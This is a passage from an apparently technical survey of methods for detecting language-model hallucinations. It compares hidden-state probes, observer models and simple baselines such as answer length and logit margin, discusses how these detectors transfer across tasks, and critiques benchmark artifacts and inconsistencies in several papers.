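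In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) present GHOST, which also combines geometry with output probabilities in a nonlinear classifier. It distinguishes "confused" hallucinations, where the internal states are unstable, from "stubborn" ones, where they settle too early. Mao and colleagues report that it outperforms other methods with access to the model's internals on four datasets that include financial questions. The combined detector's score cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the geometry.

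Better evidence comes from tests that add or remove the features while keeping the rest of the detector the same. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how widely one token's hidden states spread across layers. One feature is the log determinant of their covariance matrix. The other, circular variance, considers only direction:

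$$c = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h^{(\ell)}\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The measure is 0 if the hidden states at all layers point the same way, and 0.29 for two hidden states at right angles. The SIVR detector combines these features with token entropy and a compressed form of the hidden states, and processes the tokens in order. In one example, a model wrongly places the city of Praia in Portugal, and the log determinant jumps at the word "Portugal".

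Srey and colleagues tested SIVR on answers that the models wrote themselves. With Ministral 8B, average AUROCs were:

| Input to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread across layers | 0.713 |
| Spread across layers and token entropy | 0.763 |
| Hidden states | 0.755 |
| Compressed hidden states, spread and token entropy | 0.781 |

The full detector beats hidden states alone by 0.026. Some of that gain may come from token entropy, which made a large difference when added to the spread features. No version combines hidden states and entropy without spread, so the contribution of spread is unknown.

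Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) provide a more direct test in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*. Their detector, LOTUS, summarises the hidden states of nine consecutive layers by their highest values, by their 5th and 95th percentiles over the tokens, and by the same percentiles of the change between layers. They tested it on answers that two models generated for four sets of questions. Using only the hidden-state percentiles lowered AUROC by an average of 0.001, while using only the change features lowered it by 0.011. Change between layers evidently carries much of the same information, but adds almost nothing once a detector has the hidden states of several layers.

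### Supplied answers and the model's own

In two studies, detectors built from supplied answers did much worse on the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. A probe scored 0.943 on supplied answers, but the mean shift learned from those answers scored only 0.477 on the model's own. The mean shift for the model's own answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Cho and colleagues had Qwen2-7B answer multiple-choice questions, which avoids disputes about whether an answer is correct. AUROC fell from 0.957 for supplied answers to 0.688 for the model's choices.

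A detector can still work on generated answers if it learns from them. LOTUS reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.92 when trained and tested on generated answers, with no question appearing in both sets. A detector could score well partly by recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers, so Sharma and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. AUROC was still 0.81 to 0.88 in the four combinations of model and dataset they report. To monitor a model's own answers, it is therefore better to label a sample of them than to rely on ready-made pairs.

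### What the labels contribute

The procedure for finding a mean shift works the same way for any two labels. If the labels marked formal and informal answers, it would give a direction for formality, and swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" would reverse the direction. The detector's notion of correctness comes from the labels, and the geometry is useful because it lets the detector apply that notion to new answers.

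Cho and colleagues trained some probes to predict correctness and others to predict semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement among repeated answers. On TruthfulQA, the probes trained on correctness labels separated right answers from wrong ones, but those trained on semantic entropy did not. The hidden states contained the necessary information in both cases, so the difference came from the training labels.

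A detector therefore inherits the faults of its labels. If annotators share a misconception, the detector will learn to treat it as correct. Many studies of generated answers label them automatically instead. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, mark an answer as correct if its wording or meaning is similar enough to a reference answer. This could mark a correct answer wrong if it differs too much from the reference. Labels can also mean different things in different datasets. A wrong answer in TruthfulQA is usually a common misconception, whereas a bad reply in FaithDial departs from its source and may still be true. Lee and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why their three datasets have mean shifts in nearly unrelated directions.

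## Transfer to other tasks, subjects and models

In ordinary use, detectors are applied to questions unlike those in their training data. Trained detectors often transfer between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, but they may do no better than guessing on dissimilar tasks, such as arithmetic or biology after training on trivia. Training on several datasets usually helps. A probe trained on one model's hidden states does not work on another model's. However, text written by one model can be run through a second model, and probes trained on the second model's hidden states detect unsupported claims in that text well.

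### Cosine similarity between directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The six answers in the earlier worked example had a mean shift of (3, 0). Suppose the right answers in a second task have hidden states (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the wrong ones have (−1, 3), (0, 3) and (1, 3). The mean shift is (0, 3), so the cosine between the two directions is 0. The second task's direction separates its answers perfectly. But projecting these hidden states onto the first task's direction keeps only the first coordinate, which is −1, 0 and 1 in both groups, so AUROC is 0.5.

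More generally, if $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the mean shifts of two tasks, the gap between task B's averages along task A's direction is:

$$\frac{\delta_A\cdot\delta_B}{\lVert\delta_A\rVert} = \lVert\delta_B\rVert\cos\theta$$

A cosine of 0.12 therefore leaves only 12% of the gap. The table shows the effect on AUROC, assuming that the averages of task B's two groups are 1.5 standard deviations apart along task B's own direction and that the hidden states in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

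| Cosine between the two directions | AUROC on task B with task A's direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.38 |

Real hidden states spread much more in some directions than in others, so the cosine between two directions predicts transfer only roughly. If answers vary little along a direction taken from another task, even a small gap between reliable and unreliable answers can separate them. The weights of a trained probe are even harder to compare, because they cancel unrelated variation, which can differ between tasks. Noise also makes two directions look less alike than they are when each is estimated from only a few dozen answers.

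### Failures between tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes transfer between datasets. Three open models answered questions from seven datasets, and another language model marked the answers. The researchers then trained a separate logistic regression probe on each dataset. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but probes trained on biology or maths questions did not transfer well to other subjects.

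With Qwen2.5 7B, most cosines between probes were below 0.5, but the cosine for two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, was above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59), so the cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lost. Azizian and colleagues call it the cause of the loss, but other causes could explain much of the remaining variation.

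They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero. These performed about as well as ordinary probes. For most pairs of tasks, the dimensions with non-zero weights overlapped by less than 15%, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The low overlap may not mean that the model represents correctness separately for each task, because when several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep one of them almost arbitrarily. Lee and colleagues selected dimensions in a similar way from different portions of the same data, and only 4 of the top 20 stayed the same.

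Azizian and colleagues tested whether a new task's direction is a combination of known ones. They restricted a probe to weighted sums of the other six tasks' directions and used labels from the new task to choose the weights. This probe did worse than one trained on the new task without that restriction, as did a probe trained on the other six datasets together. A mixture of 16 small neural networks, with another network selecting which to use for each answer, only matched the linear probe trained on the same six datasets, so a more complex classifier did not improve transfer.

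Poor transfer also makes thresholds unreliable. With the default threshold, probes trained on the other tasks accepted 34% of the wrong answers on a new task on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of tests. A more cautious way of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

Studies of supplied answers found similar differences between datasets. The mean shifts in Lee and colleagues' three datasets have a cosine similarity of only about 0.12. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims. The probes' average AUROCs for eight models were between 0.39 and 0.66, far below their scores on TruthfulQA.

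On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. Cho and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions being nearly orthogonal (absolute cosine 0.08). Orthogonality explains scores near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.18. The TruthfulQA probes probably also detect some property that is associated with right answers in TruthfulQA but with wrong ones in HaluEval, which has a very different format.

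Detectors of unsupported claims can fail in the same way. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. With Llama 2 7B, logistic regression's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the other methods scored 0.48 to 0.55. They also tested ReDeEP, which scores a response by how much the model draws on the source text and how much on its own stored knowledge. On a third dataset, Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.62 when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

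These classifiers may have learned little that could transfer. RAGTruth combines three tasks with very different error rates, so a classifier can score well on the whole set by recognising the task. A logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 when trained and tested on the same task, and 0.45 to 0.56 when trained on one task and tested on another.

### Transfer between similar tasks

The best transfer results come from short factual statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. Accuracy was 0.96 with one Llama 2 model and 0.99 with another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could produce this result, using a classifier given only short sequences of words. Its accuracy was 0.50, so the probes must have used something beyond surface wording.

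Whether a probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for the simplest factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. It may occur because early layers mainly represent whether words belong together. "Paris is not in France" is false, but it pairs the same names as the true statement "Paris is in France".

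*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a wider range of material with Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes scored above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statements also worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not work on these statements, and probes trained on one further type of lie scored about 0.28 on them. Transfer between sycophancy and the other statements was much better in base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so that training seems to move the directions apart.

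The labels used in training may matter too. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) suspected that ordinary probes rely on clues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" to the end of each answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether the word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so length or style alone could not predict the label.

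They trained probes on TriviaQA answers from three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and AUROC on new TriviaQA questions was 0.69 to 0.76. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Conventional probes, trained on right-or-wrong labels, scored 0.61 to 0.69 on HaluEval and 0.54 to 0.64 on PopQA, and did worse in five of the six comparisons. The two kinds of probe also used different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues also found transfer on questions of this kind.

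The neural network beat every linear probe in five of the six tests on new datasets, which appears to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a linear probe is enough. The labels may explain this, because they depend on both whether the answer is right and which word follows it. "True" is accurate for right answers and "False" for wrong ones. A weighted sum of one feature for the answer and one for the word cannot express that rule, so a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the two in its hidden states.

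In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) learned a mean shift from 50 science questions and used it to choose between multiple-choice answers to other questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer with the highest probability per token.

| Test questions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
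| Science (same dataset) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The science direction helped with most school subjects but hurt on sentence completion, where the right answer is the most plausible continuation. It helped a little on TruthfulQA, but a direction learned from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy there by 38 to 45 points.

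The biology results don't fit Armstrong and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, which is that the directions are nearly orthogonal. In the Qwen and Llama models, the cosine between the science and biology directions was below 0.16, yet the science direction worked on biology. For Qwen, it worked better than the biology direction, which gave no improvement. The biology direction came from only 10 to 30 examples, so the low cosine may be largely due to noise.

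The science direction also failed on free-form answers. The model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and using the science direction to choose among them gave an accuracy of 35.3%. Taking the model's most likely answer gave 36.0%, and choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues blame the format, since the direction came from short answers and the model often wrote full sentences.

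Even a precisely measured cosine of zero between two probes' directions would not prove that a model represents truth in separate ways. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several orthogonal directions that each control whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. They found five in Qwen2.5 7B, and removing any of the sampled combinations of these directions from the hidden states flipped the model's correct answers every time. Two probes could therefore find orthogonal directions that affect the same behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate of flipped answers fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five.

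### Training on several datasets

Cho and colleagues improved transfer to a left-out dataset by training on three others. The table compares this with training on TruthfulQA alone. The last two columns are averages over science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims.

| Model | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on other datasets | Jointly trained probe on the dataset left out |
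|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-2 models | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Joint training barely helped the GPT-2 models. They are smaller than the others and, unlike them, were not trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction training.

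These results look much better than those of Azizian and colleagues, who also trained on several datasets and tested on another, but differences between the studies could explain the gap. Cho and colleagues supplied short right and wrong answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models had written. Azizian and colleagues also tested a wider range of tasks, including multi-step maths problems, and used layers at or near the end of the model instead of the layer that worked best. Finally, Cho and colleagues compared joint training with a probe that was often close to guessing, while Azizian and colleagues compared it with a probe trained on the target task.

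Training on every task can produce one direction that works for all of them, even when the tasks' own directions are orthogonal. In the worked example, the direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both (3, 0) and (0, 3), so it works reasonably well for both tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a probe trained on all the paper's types of data does well on each of them. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than training on each separately, and that adding up the seven separate probes' weights worked about as well. These results don't show that the shared direction would work for a task outside the training data, because that task's direction could be orthogonal to all the others.

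The choice of training data also affects transfer. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) compares directions learned from three collections of true and false claims. Two of the collections contain standalone statements, and accuracy fell by 5 to 10% relative to its original level when a direction learned from one was tested on the other. The direction learned from the third collection, whose claims depend on retrieved documents, lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy.

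### Observer models

A probe assigns a weight to each dimension of one model's hidden states, and dimension 500 in one model has no relation to dimension 500 in another. Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2 probe to the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium. Applying the GPT-2 Medium probe to GPT-2 gave 0.50, and tests between GPT-2 and Qwen2 7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. A new model therefore needs a new probe, and outsiders can't train one for a closed commercial model.

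An observer model, a separate open model that reads the finished text, avoids both problems. The probe uses the observer's hidden states instead of those of the model that wrote the text. Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) described such a detector in *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?*, a post from the company Baseten. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested the approach in detail on RAGTruth.

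Their observer reads the source passages, the question and the response in one pass, without generating any text. The method averages the hidden states of the response's tokens at a layer near the middle, rescales the values to a common scale, reduces them to 512 dimensions and applies logistic regression. They trained the classifier on 15,090 of RAGTruth's responses and tested it on 2,700 others. Six models, including GPT-4, had written the responses.

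AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Asking the same four observers directly whether a response contained unsupported claims gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, although Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one untuned prompt. Averaging the 14B probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, which looks for unsupported passages in the text, raised AUROC to 0.924.

The combined figures are somewhat inflated because the writers differ so much in reliability. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 56%, so a probe could score higher by recognising the writer. For responses by a single writer, the 14B observer's AUROC ranged from 0.81 for GPT-4 to 0.92 for Llama 2 13B and averaged 0.857. The probe does not seem to need training examples from every writer, since leaving one writer out changed AUROC by roughly 0.02 at most.

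Without retraining, the four observer probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval, scoring 0.84 to 0.94 on its questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its conversations and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. These scores are far better than the near-chance results that Dubanowska and colleagues got after training on the same dataset. The test sets were different, but the design of the probe may also have helped. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, averaging over the response beat using a single token by at least 0.07. Without the reduction to 512 dimensions or stronger regularisation, the probe nearly memorised its training data and AUROC fell to between 0.79 and 0.85.

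In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested a harder task, finding the exact token where a hallucination begins. They compared Mistral 7B's own hidden states with those of a smaller observer, SmolLM2 1.7B, on the same Mistral responses. Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination, so they used the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores 0.005. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are starting points, and recall is the share of starting points that the detector flags.

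| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2 as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with sequence rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and sequence rules | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with sequence rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The sequence rules account for which labels can follow each other, so a hallucination can't continue before it has begun. The observer did better with these rules and slightly worse without them. With 57 starting points and a single training run, a difference such as 0.242 against 0.221 could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that a smaller observer can roughly match the writer's own hidden states on this task, but not that it is better.

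### Private knowledge of the writer

If an observer model that only reads a response detects errors as well as a probe on the model that wrote it, the probe need not rely on an internal signal that the writing model was guessing. The source and the response contain everything the observer needs to judge whether a claim is unsupported. For claims about the world, it can draw on facts from its own training. Probes tested on supplied answers already work this way, since the probed model only reads the answers.

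Equal performance does not rule out private knowledge, because the writer and the observer could succeed for different reasons. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a matching probe on the writers' own hidden states, so we can't tell from their results how much an observer misses.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private knowledge more directly. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the question alone. These came either from that model or from another of similar size. Overall, the other models' hidden states worked about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so information that predicts one model's correctness also helps to predict another's.

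They therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In maths there was no consistent advantage. Part of the factual gap may arise because a probe that has learned to rely on the other model's chances of success is misled on these questions. But this explanation still requires hidden states to contain information specific to the model that produced them.

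The factual advantage grew towards the later layers, which Ashuach and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from each model retrieving its own stored facts. Combining a writer's hidden states with an observer's may therefore be more useful than using either alone. This fits Tan and colleagues' earlier finding that adding a probe on a second model improved detection of errors that the first model repeats every time.

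## Benchmark artifacts and simpler baselines

Observer models can detect errors without the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, and some methods need no hidden states at all. In several tests, the length of an answer, its wording or the model's output scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as detectors based on activation geometry. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to errors, unless the test also measures these simpler methods. In these comparisons, label-free detectors often do no better than the simpler methods. Probes usually do better, but sometimes only very slightly.

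### How a detector can score well for the wrong reason

A probe learns whatever separates the right and wrong answers in its training data. If the wrong answers in a dataset average 30 words and the right ones 10, a probe could score well just by flagging long answers, because hidden states contain information about length. It would then also flag long answers that are correct. Label-free statistics can have the same problem without any training, because many of them change with the number of tokens.

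An artifact is a shortcut that comes from how a dataset was built. In some datasets, the right answer comes from a reference and the wrong one from a language model, so the two may differ in style as well as correctness.

The label can also be predictable from the question alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), answer accuracy was 62%, 33% and 20% in the three categories of question, so the category alone predicts errors well. A probe on hidden states was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier built from features of the prompt. That difference was smaller than the variation between parts of the data, and the probe did slightly worse on questions about obscure subjects.

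In a more extreme case, one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) labels answers by whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. For a Qwen model, the identifier alone predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe on hidden states could match this score by recognising identifiers, without detecting anything about the model's reliability.

### The PARALLAX comparison

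Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that artifacts explain much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested four of the methods on two of the datasets with eleven other open models, which had 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They classify four of the datasets as teacher-forced. They describe prompts that contain both a right and a wrong answer, and a diagram shows these answers labeled "Correct" and "Hallucination". A detector could then find the label in the text. Ordinary teacher forcing runs the model over one answer at a time, so this objection doesn't apply to every study that uses the same datasets.

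Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control called TXTEMB to measure how well wording alone identifies wrong answers. It represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer. It uses no hidden states, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a detector's result as suspect unless its AUROC is at least 0.05 higher than TXTEMB's.

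This control uses the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use does not have, so the score of 0.98 does not show that wrong answers can be recognised from their wording alone. The formula also gives a single number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how TXTEMB ranks individual answers. Detectors also do not always exploit differences in wording. On the legal questions, TXTEMB scored 0.89, but most of the methods that use hidden states scored about 0.5.

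Repeating a test with answers the model wrote freely gives better evidence. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, applies logistic regression to the differences between hidden states at four layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with supplied answers and 0.62 with answers the model wrote freely. The prompt format may explain only part of the drop, since a model's own mistakes also differ from those an experimenter supplies. Cho and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved from supplied answers to the model's own choices.

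The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods with Llama 3.3 70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify RAGTruth and HaluBench (a set of questions from several fields) as live generation.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXTEMB (text only) | 0.98 | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT (probe) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
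| PRISM (probe with a prompt about truth) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Activation variance (probe) | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Average log probability of tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Most of the label-free methods scored close to chance on most datasets. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA each averaged 0.88 over the twelve models, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten further answers, averaged 0.56. Using the hidden states instead of the differences between layers also gave 0.88, so the differences did not improve the average.

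### Contradictions within PARALLAX

Several of these results conflict with other parts of the paper. The text gives AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method on RAGTruth and presents the dataset as an unsolved problem, but the table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. The paper also says that one label-free method did better than chance on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.57, but reports elsewhere that no method was significantly better than chance.

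Even without these contradictions, the results would not show that detection on RAGTruth is impossible. DRIFT had 49,164 input features and was trained on at most 400 responses. Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probes, trained on about 15,000 responses, did far better on the same dataset. RAGTruth also may not test live generation for these models. Six older models wrote its responses, so if Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the dataset's own labels, Llama 3.3 was processing text written by other models.

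The control on HaluBench, TXTEMB, also has two reported scores, 0.77 in the table and about 0.50 in a figure. The claim that wording reveals nothing about reliability in live generation relies on the figure, but the paper's calculation of DRIFT's advantage over the control, 0.144, fits the table. At 0.77, text alone would provide most of the probes' improvement over guessing, which makes their success on HaluBench less impressive. A probe on layer 16 of 80, where hidden states probably still reflect wording more than meaning, already scored 0.74.

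DRIFT's scores vary between tables. Its score on the medical questions is 0.55 in the main results, 0.89 in a table of verified results and 0.40 in the transfer test, even though the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset there too. TruthfulQA is described as teacher-forced in the main text but as live generation in the appendices. DRIFT beats TXTEMB by only 0.04 on TruthfulQA, a margin too small to pass the paper's own test for artifacts.

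Many of the weak results may reflect how Hussain and Kantarcioglu implemented the methods. Their version of HalluShift is a single cosine distance between two layers, whereas the original trains a neural network on many measures of change. Their SAPLMA is a logistic regression instead of a neural network, and it scored 0.54 on HaluEval, where Cho and colleagues' probes scored 0.99. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's reproducibility notes give a temperature of zero for all generated text, but their methods section describes ten random samples. If the notes are right, the model would write the same answer every time, so EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT would have no disagreement to measure, and EigenScore's 0.50 would not be evidence against the method.

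The activation variance method trains a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten answers, and it scores 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest this is because models state common myths consistently, which reverses the usual relationship between variance and error. But a probe trained on TruthfulQA labels should have learned the reversed relationship. A likelier cause is that the variance depends only on the question, so the right and wrong answers to a question have identical features. Hussain and Kantarcioglu split the data by label and do not say whether they kept both answers to a question in the same set. If one answer is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises the training answer's label will get the test answer wrong.

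Because of these problems, PARALLAX is better evidence about supplied answers than about which detector is best. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 agrees with other studies. The near-chance results for label-free methods are plausible, since other groups have also had trouble reproducing those methods, but PARALLAX's figures may be too low.

### Answer length and wording

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length can distort a test by affecting either the detector's score or the labels.

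Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. An answer counts as wrong if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. If the reference is a single word and an answer of $n$ words contains it once, the score is:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

For the reference "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50 and counts as right, but a correct ten-word sentence scores 0.18 and counts as wrong. Any answer of six or more words is marked wrong, so a detector that responds to length will seem to detect errors.

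The researchers had three people check 200 answers by Mistral 7B. The people agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE-L, compared with 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

Changing the labels had a large effect on the detectors. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

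| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Hidden score | 0.63 | 0.51 |

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, the largest in the study, but it divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the fall is 31%. With Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity did slightly better on average with the new labels than with the old ones.

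Geometric scores follow length closely. The correlation between EigenScore and length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and for effective rank it was 0.76 and 0.80. The researchers therefore tried using length as a detector. They gave the models five example answers to standardise the format, and used GPT-4o-mini's labels. Average AUROCs over three datasets were:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
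|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length among ten answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Effective rank | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The length of a single answer did about as well as effective rank, and with Mistral it also matched EigenScore. Semantic entropy did slightly better than every length measure. Length may be partly a real warning sign, since a model may produce longer answers to questions it can't answer correctly. But a detector that only counts words would miss short wrong answers, and a model could avoid detection by giving short answers. Testing a detector on right and wrong answers of similar length would show whether it detects anything beyond length.

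Repeating text shows the problem with the labels. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, AUROC on NQ-Open with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96, even though the repetition did not change whether any answer was true.

Simple baselines can use properties other than length. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels based on keywords, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two strong language models judged the answers instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these labels, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for a model with 4 billion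 parameters.

The features did so well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. The same features would probably be less useful on fluent answers of a standard length. Villuri and colleagues also tested probes on hidden states from just before the answer. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat all of these probes on new kinds of problem.

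### The logit margin

The model's output scores are another simple baseline. If a model must answer YES or NO, its logit margin is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, and it picks YES when the margin is above zero. The margin is a single number that the model computes anyway, and using it as a detector requires no training.

To compare probes with the margin, Villuri and colleagues used a task in which the wording of the answer can't help. The model is given premises and a proposed conclusion, and must classify whether the conclusion follows. The task has 600 sets of premises, covering 30 logical structures with 20 topics each. Each set appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

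Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model, output YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data, but the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information was already in the output. Without the logit margin for comparison, the probe result would seem to show that the hidden states encoded answers missing from the model's output.

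The model said YES every time because all its margins were positive. For example, if the margins were 4 and 3.5 for two valid conclusions and 2.5 and 2 for two invalid ones, the model would say YES to all four, even though the valid conclusions have higher margins. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would make every answer correct. In the experiment, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold, about 2.9, using 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this with each structure held out in turn and got an accuracy of 81%.

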